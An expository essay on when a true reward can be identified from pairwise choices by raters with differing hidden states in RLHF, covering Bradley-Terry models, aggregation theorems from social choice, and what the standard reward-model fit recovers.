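# When a true reward can be identified from the choices of differing raters with hidden states

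## Choices, rewards and what identification means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that assigns any answer a number called the reward, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive high rewards. Economists have inferred values from choices in much the same way since the 1970s, and they call this number utility. In both fields, the people choosing differ in taste, care and knowledge, and the data contain little information about these differences. Identification concerns what could be learned about the reward from an unlimited number of such choices.

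### How choices train a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The comparison used for training consists of the prompt, the two answers and the winner, and doesn't include the rater's reasons.

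A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. In the simplest version the model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. For this the developer needs a formula that turns two rewards into a probability of choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write x for the prompt and y and y′ for the answers. The win probability of y, the share of choices in which raters prefer it to y′, is then

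P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen over another with the same reward, a 73 per cent chance if its reward is higher by one and an 88 per cent chance if its reward is higher by two.

Random utility theory supplies a derivation. Suppose that the rater forms a total for each answer, its reward plus a random term, and picks the answer with the larger total. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from this assumption, with independent random terms that follow the Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel term falls below a value ε is exp(−e^(−ε)), and its density is e^(−ε) · exp(−e^(−ε)), as Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) set out in their lecture notes. Let d be the reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′) and let ε be the random term of y. Answer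 y wins when the random term of y′ is smaller than ε + d, which for a given ε has probability exp(−e^(−ε−d)). Averaging over ε gives

P = ∫ e^(−ε) · exp(−e^(−ε)) · exp(−e^(−ε−d)) dε.

Now put t = e^(−ε). The integral becomes

P = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed terms would lead to a different S-shaped curve, the probit, as Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, notes. Much of the appeal of the Gumbel distribution is that the integral comes out so simply.

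The formula restricts which win probabilities are possible, because it makes the log odds of a choice, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal to the reward difference, and differences add up. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 0.5 higher than C's, then A's must be 1.5 higher than C's, and A must beat C 82 per cent of the time. Ten answers to one prompt have 45 pairwise win probabilities, which the model must fit with nine free parameters, according to the general count in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Dong and colleagues give an example that no reward can fit, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The three log odds should sum to zero, but they sum to 3 ln 2, about 2.08. Three equally large groups of raters produce this pattern if one group ranks the answers ABC, another BCA and the last CAB, and every rater always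 follows their group's ranking.

According to Fang and colleagues, Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 to measure "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Daniel McFadden brought its many-option form, the logit, into economics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he started from a population with differing tastes, in which the attributes of the options determine where people switch from one to another. McFadden's team tested the approach on San Francisco's BART railway. They forecast that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The result in 1975 was 6.2 per cent, although the team had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk. In 1987 John Rust extended the logit to sequences of choices by people who look ahead.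 Computer scientists approached the same problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields derive the same choice formula from different assumptions. Rust's choosers act on something the observer cannot see, whereas the agents in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gain from randomness itself. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) follows this work through to direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO writes the reward as a log ratio of the model's probabilities after and before training.

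### Raters with hidden states

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) drops the assumption, made so far, that all raters share one reward. It defines hidden context as any information that affects the choices but is not available to the reward model. In its example, a company's chatbot advises students on college admission. Most of the customers who rate it have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score answers lower if they mention the grant, which hurts the students who need that information.

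The term rater state, written s, will cover anything unrecorded about a rater at the moment of choice that affects the choice. Each state has its own rewards, and the observed win probability is the mean over the states present in the data:

P(y beats y′) = E_s[σ(r(x,y,s) − r(x,y′,s))].

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the training signal in this form. The mean is taken outside σ, and because σ is nonlinear, the result generally differs from applying σ to the mean reward difference. Suppose half the choices come from a state in which y leads by 3 in reward and half from a state in which y trails by 1. The two win probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, and their mean is 0.61. A Bradley-Terry fit converts 0.61 into a reward difference of 0.45, whereas the mean of the two differences is 1.

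A rater's hidden state may be lasting or passing. A lasting state, or type, such as a settled liking for short replies, stays fixed across the rater's answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models the whole population as a mix of types, each with its own reward function. A passing state, such as fatigue or distress at the previous item, can change from one answer to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that such strain shifts what raters reward. They concede that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, and little concerns people who rank answers. They also report that the available data sets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers, but usually nothing on workload, breaks or earlier items. In their view, passing states that are independent and centred on a stable preference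 act like extra noise, which averages away in a larger data set. However, more data do not always remove the effect of such states. If a passing state adds 2 to a true difference of 1 half the time and subtracts 2 otherwise, it produces the differences of 3 and −1 used above. As data accumulate, the observed share then approaches 0.61, not the 0.73 that a difference of 1 implies.

A rater state can alter five things, and the question about the South African president can illustrate them all.

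| What the state alters | Where it enters the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | The reward r(x,y,s) itself | The rater dislikes being told to check a recent source |
| Precision | A factor that multiplies the reward difference | A tired rater picks almost at random |
| Attention | Some features drop out of the comparison | A hurried rater compares length and skips the names |
| Belief | The reward of the answer as the rater understands it | The rater thinks that Zuma is still in office |
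| Items seen | The mix of states behind each pair | South African raters receive the question more often than others |

Taste, precision, attention and belief all change the quantity inside σ. The assignment of items to raters instead changes the weights in the mean, so two pairs of answers can have different win probabilities merely because different people judged them. A single vote for the Zuma answer could come from a taste for brevity, a random click, a skipped name or an outdated belief.

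### What unlimited data could settle

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, defines the concept in terms of three things: the facts that unlimited data of a given kind would reveal, the quantity of interest, and a model, meaning the assumptions about how the data arise. The quantity is identified if the model and the revealed facts leave only one possible value for it. When each rater makes one anonymous choice, the revealed facts are the win probabilities for each pair of answers. When several choices carry the same rater's identifier, the facts also include how often particular choices occur together. The quantity of interest may be a whole reward function, the average reward across raters, or only the sign of one reward difference.

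Identification is separate from estimation and comes before it. A thousand independent answers estimate the earlier win probability of 0.61 with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a hundred thousand reduce the error to about 0.15 points. But no number of answers to this one question can show whether all raters share a reward difference of 0.45 or whether half have a difference of 3 and half a difference of −1. Two accounts are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for everything observed. According to Lewbel, economists met this problem as early as 1915, when Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More records of price and quantity would have made the estimate of that supply curve more precise but would not have identified the demand curve.

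An analyst can always remove an ambiguity by assumption. If the analyst assumes that all raters share one reward and that the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the difference is identified and equals 0.45. Only the assumption rules out the divided population, and the data cannot show that the assumption is wrong.

Lewbel calls a quantity point identified when the data leave only one possible value for it. Under partial identification, also called set identification, the data rule out some values but leave several. In the Pell Grant example, suppose, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do for illustration, that 80 per cent of the customers have high incomes. Suppose also that 61 per cent of all choices favour the answer without the grant. If every low-income customer chose that answer, the share among high-income customers would be (0.61 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.51. If no low-income customer did, it would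 be 0.61/0.80, or 0.76. The true share lies between these two values. If the high-income customers share one reward, their reward difference therefore lies between 0.05 and 1.17, so the data identify its sign but not its exact size. The data don't narrow the share among low-income customers at all, since any share from none to all of them fits.

### What no choice can reveal

Even when all raters are alike, their choices cannot identify the level or scale of a reward. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a set of course notes, states that choice probabilities do not change if we add a constant to every option's utility or multiply all utilities, including their random terms, by a positive number.

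In RLHF the constant can be different for every prompt. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so replacing r(x,y) with r(x,y) + c(x) adds c(x) to both sides of each comparison, and it cancels. Rawat works through a small DPO example in which a machine has low or high mileage, which plays the part of the prompt, and the operator keeps or replaces its engine. The true reward for keeping the engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it earns −0.5 at either. The DPO formula returns rewards for keeping and replacing of 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct at each mileage (1.5 at low and 0.7 at high), but keeping the engine now seems slightly better at high mileage than at low, although its true reward there is 0.8 lower. A reward model's scores for answers to different prompts can have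 the same error. Comparing them requires an added assumption, for instance that the same feature weights apply everywhere and no prompt has its own constant. With hidden states the constant can also vary from rater to rater, as c(x,s), without changing any choice.

The scale of the noise sets the unit of reward. If the Gumbel terms have scale τ, the win probability is σ((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/τ), so doubling both the rewards and τ doesn't change it. Dong and colleagues set τ to 1, as most work on reward models does, at least implicitly. A reward difference of 1 then means that the response with the higher reward wins with odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1. Ratios of reward differences don't depend on this convention. If A's reward exceeds B's by twice as much as C's exceeds D's, that remains true under any change of constant or unit.

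Setting τ to 1 loses no generality for a single rater with steady noise. For a population, it assumes that all raters are equally precise, but a careless rater with a strong preference can have the same win probability as a careful rater with a weak one. Averaging the raters' rewards also requires a common unit, which their choices alone do not determine.

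## Which reward counts as the true one

Suppose two raters, Ann and Bob, compare a long answer with a short one. When they are rested, Ann's reward for the long answer is 3 higher than for the short one, and Bob's is 1 lower. Fatigue lowers the long answer's reward relative to the short one's by 4 for each of them, and both are tired for half of their choices. They then choose the long answer 37 per cent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit places its reward 0.51 below that of the short one. Whether that sign is right depends on what the developer wants to learn. The table lists five candidates for the true reward, assuming that Ann's and Bob's rewards have the same unit.

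| Target | Definition | Long answer minus short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | One r(x,y) that holds for every rater in every state | Does not exist |
| A rater's own reward | The mean of one rater's rewards over their passing states | 1 for Ann, −3 for Bob |
| Average reward | The mean of the raters' own rewards | −1 |
| Distribution of rewards | The share of raters who hold each reward function | Half at 1, half at −3 |
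| Reference-state reward | A rater's reward when rested, informed and attentive | 3 for Ann, −1 for Bob, 1 on average |

The average reward is higher for the short answer, while the reference-state average is higher for the long one. A developer who knew everything about Ann and Bob would still have to choose between these two targets. The distribution has to cover whole reward functions, because we could know that half the raters like long answers and half like formal ones without knowing whether the same raters like both.

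It is hard to represent groups with opposite tastes with a single reward for each answer. Suppose half the raters give a partisan answer a reward of 3, the opposing answer −3 and a neutral answer 1, while the other half reverse the two partisan rewards. Each partisan answer averages 0 and the neutral answer averages 1, so the neutral answer ranks first. If everyone's reward for the neutral answer falls to −1, the two partisan answers tie for first, although each is the least favourite of half the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related question of what an aggregate measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable.

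### The case for the average reward

The average is the target in much recent work, including that of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*. They justify it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rebuild the proof from three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the probability-weighted mean of the utilities of its outcomes.
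- The moral ranking of gambles follows the same theory.
- A gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. This premise is called ex-ante Pareto.

A chatbot that can give Ann and Bob separate answers illustrates the proof. Each person's worst answer has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. The moral value is 0 when both get their worst answer and 1 when both get their best. Let w be the moral value when Ann gets her best answer and Bob gets his worst, and v the moral value of the reverse. An answer with utility a for Ann is as good for her as a gamble that yields her best answer with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets his worst answer either way, ex-ante Pareto makes Ann's answer and the gamble equally good overall, so the moral value is a·w. Likewise, the moral value is b·v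 when Bob gets an answer with utility b for him and Ann gets her worst.

Now compare two coin flips. In the joint flip, heads gives both people these intermediate answers and tails gives both their worst. In the split flip, heads gives only Ann the intermediate answer and tails gives only Bob the intermediate answer. Ann and Bob each face the same chances either way, so the two flips are equally good overall. If x is the moral value of both receiving their intermediate answers, the joint flip is worth x/2 and the split flip (a·w + b·v)/2. Therefore

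x = a·w + b·v,

and the overall value is a weighted sum of personal utilities.

Critics have attacked each premise. The split flip always leaves one person with the worst answer, so someone who cares about equal results may prefer the joint flip, even though neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to prefer it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Other critics reject independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never changes which is better. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin for a single prize is fairer than giving it to Ann violates independence in the moral ranking.

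Amartya Sen accepted the derivation but questioned whether the utilities in it measure well-being, since they also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one has 10 units and the other has none, though total well-being is the same. Adding up these utilities therefore favours the worse off, unlike classical utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself.

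The gap is even wider for reward models, because the unit of a Bradley-Terry reward comes from noise in choices between definite answers, and raters never choose between gambles. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries. His argument supports adding up some measure of each person's good. But it does not show that a rater's log odds of choice are proportional to the theorem's utilities, so it does not show that the fitted reward is that measure.

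The weights raise a separate difficulty. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) explains that in Harsanyi's original version the weights can be negative, need not be unique, and may depend on the utility functions they multiply. A stronger Pareto condition makes them positive. They become unique if, for each person, there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. To make the weights equal, d'Aspremont and Mongin let the utility scales vary and add anonymity, the condition that exchanging two people's utility levels leaves the overall value unchanged. Anonymity makes sense only if a utility of 1 means the same for Ann as for Bob.

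### A common unit for different raters

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) examines how much comparison between people an average needs. It considers rules that turn individual utilities into a collective ranking of at least three options, and shows that only ranking by the sum of utilities meets four conditions. The first two are anonymity and strong Pareto, which is the Pareto principle applied to definite options. The third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ranking of any options to depend only on people's utilities for those options. The fourth requires the ranking to stay the same if each person's utilities shift by a constant of their own and everyone's are multiplied by one common positive factor.

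A two-person example shows why these conditions lead to a sum. Ann's utilities are 5 for option A and 2 for option B, and Bob's are 1 and 4, so both options total 6. Adding 1 to both of Bob's utilities cannot change the ranking. Option A now gives Ann 5 and Bob 2, and option B gives Ann 2 and Bob 5. The options differ only in who gets which utility, so they are equally good. The same argument shows that any two options with equal totals are equally good, and strong Pareto then ranks an option with a larger total higher.

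The constants that choices leave open, written c(x,s) above, therefore don't change how a sum or an average ranks the options, but a separate multiplier for each person can. If the ranking must stay the same when each person's utilities are multiplied by a factor of their own, then only dictatorship, in which one person's strict preference always prevails, satisfies independence and strong Pareto.

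In reward learning, a separate multiplier for each rater means that raters differ in precision. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B by 1, and the other 30 per cent choose B 98 per cent of the time. If all raters are equally precise, that 98 per cent means a difference of 4 in favour of B, so A's average advantage is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and B is better. If the minority are four times as precise as the majority, the same 98 per cent means a difference of only 1, so A's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and A is better. The choices are identical in both cases, and A wins 52 per cent of them. Aouad and colleagues use a population with equal precision to show that the standard fit, which ranks answers by their average share of wins (the Borda score), can favour the answer with the lower average reward.

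Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, appeal to the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers for choosing the average as their target. They get the common unit by assuming that all raters stop deliberating at the same threshold of evidence, and they treat this assumption as equivalent to a common noise scale in the Bradley-Terry model.

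Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the theorem's condition on units somewhat arbitrary because it allows comparisons of gains between people but not of levels, and he derives a similar result with both allowed. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves note that the sum ignores how utility is distributed, and that this feature is built into the condition. If a planner can compare levels but not gains, their other conditions, with two mild additions, lead to a rule that gives priority to the worst off. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even with both kinds of comparison, feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. Pairwise choices give no information about levels, so they suit a sum better than a rule for the worst off, but this limit of the data is not a moral argument for the sum.

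### When a rater's own choices conflict

Ann prefers the long answer when rested and the short one when tired. Averaging over the two states assumes that both deserve weight. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a criterion that avoids this assumption. It describes a choice by the available options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but not how good the options are, such as which option is the default. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that counts. Where choices conflict, the criterion leaves x and y unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

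Whether fatigue is an ancillary condition depends on who will read the text. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as ancillary if it would change when a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. The time of the choice would change, for example, but the color of a car would not. They treat hunger as part of a person's welfare, since food is worth more to someone who is hungry. A rater usually judges answers for somebody else, and the rater's fatigue would no longer be a factor if the developer decided instead, so it is ancillary. If the tired person is also the reader, a short answer may serve them better, and the reward should then depend on the reader's condition.

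Calling Ann's tired choice an error requires further evidence. Bernheim and Rangel exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, for example because attention or memory failed. They call a choice a mistake if it was made in such circumstances and the person's other choices contradict it. Their example is American pedestrians in Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If Ann skipped half of the long answer when she was tired, that choice is excluded and only her rested choice counts. If she read both answers in full and simply found the long one tedious, the conflict remains, and the criterion does not determine which choice counts. Asking Ann which choice to respect would not resolve the conflict, because her answer would be another choice made under some condition.

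Treating the reference-state reward as the true one is partly justified. Informed and attentive choices deserve priority where there is evidence of misperception, but we cannot tell from any pattern of choices that rested people have better taste. The same holds for the reward under full attention, sometimes called the deliberative reward, and for trusting only people whose choices stay the same when the framing changes.

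Applying the criterion to preference data brings two further problems. First, in the Bradley-Terry model every answer has some chance of winning, so no answer is unambiguously chosen. One could instead require a win probability above one half in every state. Bob would then count as preferring the short answer, and Ann's preference would stay undecided. Second, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is guaranteed to be free of cycles only if the data include choices from every finite set of options, and reward models usually train only on pairs. They give an example in which a person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. With these pairs alone, the criterion produces a cycle. If the data also show that the person picks a from all three, a and c become unranked and the cycle disappears.

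### Answers with no preference behind them

All five targets presuppose that raters have rewards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers, known as non-attitudes, and on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information about a person's values. The paper's other two categories are genuine preferences and measurement artefacts, as when a rater misreads the task.

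They propose four checks:

- Temporal consistency: does a rater judge the same item alike on different occasions?
- Framing consistency: does the judgement survive a rewording that keeps the meaning?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

A rater can pass all four and still differ from others about what the question means. One rater might always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", and both would be consistent.

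In the PRISM data, raters scored 683 pairs of near-identical items, and in 136 pairs the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt and answer were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

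These figures don't show how many labels lack a preference. The 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, and the classification relies on a judgement about which content could support a preference. The data are also scores, not choices between two answers, and a rater whose scores drift may still rank two answers the same way each time.

The consequences are clearer in PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a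 reward model. Part of the pattern could arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

They also consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all this. If a rater picks A in 75 per cent of contexts, a random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A. They accept that reading for constructed preferences, but they object that the model also treats a non-attitude as a preference. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A by 1 and the rest have no view and pick at random. A wins 64 per cent of the time. The average reward difference is 1 if we leave out the raters without a view, and 0.6 if we count them as indifferent. With only one anonymous choice per rater, we cannot distinguish raters who have no view from those who have considered both answers and find them equally good. For a rater who had no view until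 asked, a reference-state reward may still exist if reflection leads to the same view under any wording. If it doesn't, there is no such reward for further data to identify.

### What a trained policy uses

A developer doesn't need every feature of the chosen reward. The trained model, or policy, assigns each answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). In the standard objective, which Liu and colleagues set out, training maximises the expected reward minus γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref. The solution satisfies

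π(y|x)/π(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] · exp((r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/γ).

This formula uses only reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so the constant c(x), which cannot be inferred from choices, does not affect the policy. Multiplying all rewards by one factor has the same effect as dividing γ by it, so the overall unit matters little to a developer who tunes γ. A factor that differed between prompts would matter, because γ is the same for all prompts and could not offset it.

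The order of the answers alone is usually not enough. If the reference model gives three answers equally often and γ is 1, the policy gives the best answer 67 per cent of the time with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and 84 per cent of the time with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. No single change to γ makes the two policies agree on all three answers. Aouad and colleagues point out that the order is enough when γ is zero, since the policy then always gives the top answer. It is also enough when rewards are weighted sums of known features and the order determines the direction of the weights, because only their common scale is then unknown.

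For any policy, the mean of the raters' expected rewards equals the expected value of their average reward. A developer who wants a single policy with the highest total reward therefore needs to know only how the average reward differs between responses to the same prompt, up to a common factor. To train separate policies for different users, the developer needs these differences for each rater. To maximise the reward of the worst-off group, the developer needs the distribution of rewards and a common zero point, because the constants c(x,s) can change which group is worst off.

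## One comparison from each anonymous rater

Standard training pools comparisons from many people and ignores who made them. Liu and colleagues ask when sparse and conflicting comparisons identify an average reward or a subgroup's reward. In the simplest case, many anonymous raters each compare the same two answers once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlimited data of this kind reveal only a win probability for each pair of answers, and that the usual fit uses nothing else.

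### One win probability, many populations

Consider again the population of equally precise raters in which 70 per cent favor A by 1 and 30 per cent favor B by 4. The win probability of A is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517,

while the average reward difference is −0.5, in favor of B. If instead every rater favored A by 0.069, A would also win 51.7 per cent of the time. The two populations are observationally equivalent, and their averages have opposite signs, so the data identify neither the average nor its sign.

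The average can be even further off, because a few raters with extreme rewards can change it a lot while barely changing the win probability.

| Population | Average reward, A minus B | Win probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% favor A by 1, 30% favor B by 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% |
| Everyone favors A by 0.069 | 0.069 | 51.7% |
| 99% favor A by 0.09, 1% favor B by 100 | −0.91 | 51.7% |
| 99% favor A by 0.05, 1% favor A by 100 | 1.05 | 51.7% |

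Replacing 100 with larger numbers moves the average as far as we like in either direction, so without a limit on how strongly people can feel, the win probability is compatible with any average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who always choose the answer they value more. In their first population, half the raters favor B by 3 and half favor A by 1. In the second, half favor B by 1 and half favor A by 3. B wins half the choices in both populations, though its average advantage over A is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any method that turns such data into a ranking must return the same ranking for both, so it gets at least one wrong. With Bradley-Terry noise, the choices would distinguish these two populations, because B would win 61 per cent in the first and 39 per cent in the second, but the 70/30 example shows that noise doesn't remove the problem.

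The result depends on each rater answering only once, or at least on nobody being able to link a rater's answers. Linked answers would show how often the same person repeats a choice, and that frequency can differ between populations with the same win probability. The result also depends on the curve that turns rewards into choices. If the win probability were 1/2 + d/10 for any reward difference d between −5 and 5, the raters' mean win probability would be 1/2 plus a tenth of their mean reward difference. A would then win 45 per cent of choices in the 70/30 population, and the data would reveal the average of −0.5 exactly. The logistic curve is nearly straight only around zero, so choices are more informative about the average when the reward differences between answers are small.

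### What the usual fit recovers

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry fit converts A's 51.7 per cent share of choices into a reward difference of 0.069 and ranks A first. Stronger preferences among the minority cannot change this ranking. A calculation by Aouad and colleagues implies that once about 68 per cent of raters favor A by a reward difference of 1, A wins a majority however strongly the rest favor B. The average reward lost by choosing A can then grow without limit, although Aouad and colleagues cite worst-case bounds that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove for some methods.

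With several answers to one prompt, the fit ranks them by their Borda score, the average share of wins against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this on the premises that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any value. Their proof can be shortened a little. For answers a and c, let d = r(a) − r(c) and let P be the probability that a beats c. Training minimises the sum over pairs of −P ln σ(d) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(d)), and the derivative of this term with respect to d is σ(d) − P. At the minimum the derivatives that involve r(a) sum to zero, so

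Σ P(a beats c) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)),

where both sums run over all answers c other than a. The fitted reward must predict the right total of wins for each answer, but it may be wrong about individual pairs. Now define S(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), with the sum over all answers, including a itself. The extra term at t = r(a) is σ(0) = 1/2, so the total of wins for a, plus 1/2, equals S(r(a)). The function S is the same for every answer and always increases, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. A penalty on large rewards, which developers often add, contributes another increasing term to S and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

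A Borda ranking can go against a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. If a color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. If we remove green, which nobody ranks first, blue beats red by three votes to two.

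The fit can rank answers in the wrong order of average reward even when, for every pair, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three answers, here named D, E and F, and raters who choose without noise.

| Share of raters | Reward of D | Reward of E | Reward of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
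| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

D beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and E beats F 90 per cent of the time, so all three majorities match the averages. But D wins 60 per cent of its comparisons overall and E wins 65 per cent. Solving the equations above gives E a reward 0.15 higher than D's. The fitted model therefore predicts that D beats E only 46 per cent of the time, because E's 90 per cent win rate against F raises its fitted reward.

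This outcome also depends on how often each pair comes up. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to their frequency in the data. If raters compare D with E ten times as often as they compare either with F, the fit puts D ahead of E by 0.33, even though the raters' tastes and the win probabilities are unchanged. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking unknowingly by choosing which pairs to show.

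The other premise, that the reward can take any value, fails when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that no such linear rule can reproduce the Borda ranking in general. Dong and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result by Xiao and colleagues, that the fit respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, every recorded win probability is 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score is the number of opponents it beat, and an answer that beat all the others must come first. But the "majority" on each pair is one person's vote, and another person might have voted differently.

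Wojtowicz and colleagues interpret the fit by the reward it would give people. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the same features and that the mix of pairs is the same in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model that chooses between answers with its fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities gives each person the same expected reward as letting a randomly drawn rater make every choice. In the 70/30 example, a random rater picks A 51.7 per cent of the time, but a policy trained to give only the highest-scoring answer gives A every time.

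### How much each rater counts

Aouad and colleagues describe the fit as a reweighting of the raters. They too treat rewards as weighted sums of features. Let β be a rater's vector of weights and X the difference between the features of two answers, so that the rater favors one answer by X·β. The usual fit looks for a single vector b that serves for everyone, and its solution satisfies

E[σ(X·b) X] = E[σ(X·β) X],

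where the mean on the right runs over raters as well as pairs. This is the earlier balance of wins, with features in place of individual answers.

Suppose that X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma then simplifies both sides. For a standard normal variable Z with density φ, we have φ′(z) = −zφ(z), and integration by parts gives E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)]. The version for vectors is E[X f(X·β)] = Σβ · E[f′(X·β)]. Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves

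b · E[σ′(X·b)] = E[w(β) β], where w(β) is the mean of σ′(X·β) over pairs.

The factor multiplying b is positive, so b points in the direction of a weighted mean of the raters' vectors. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the weight w(β) is the average variance of a rater's choices. It is 1/4 for a rater who picks at random and approaches zero for one whose choices are nearly deterministic.

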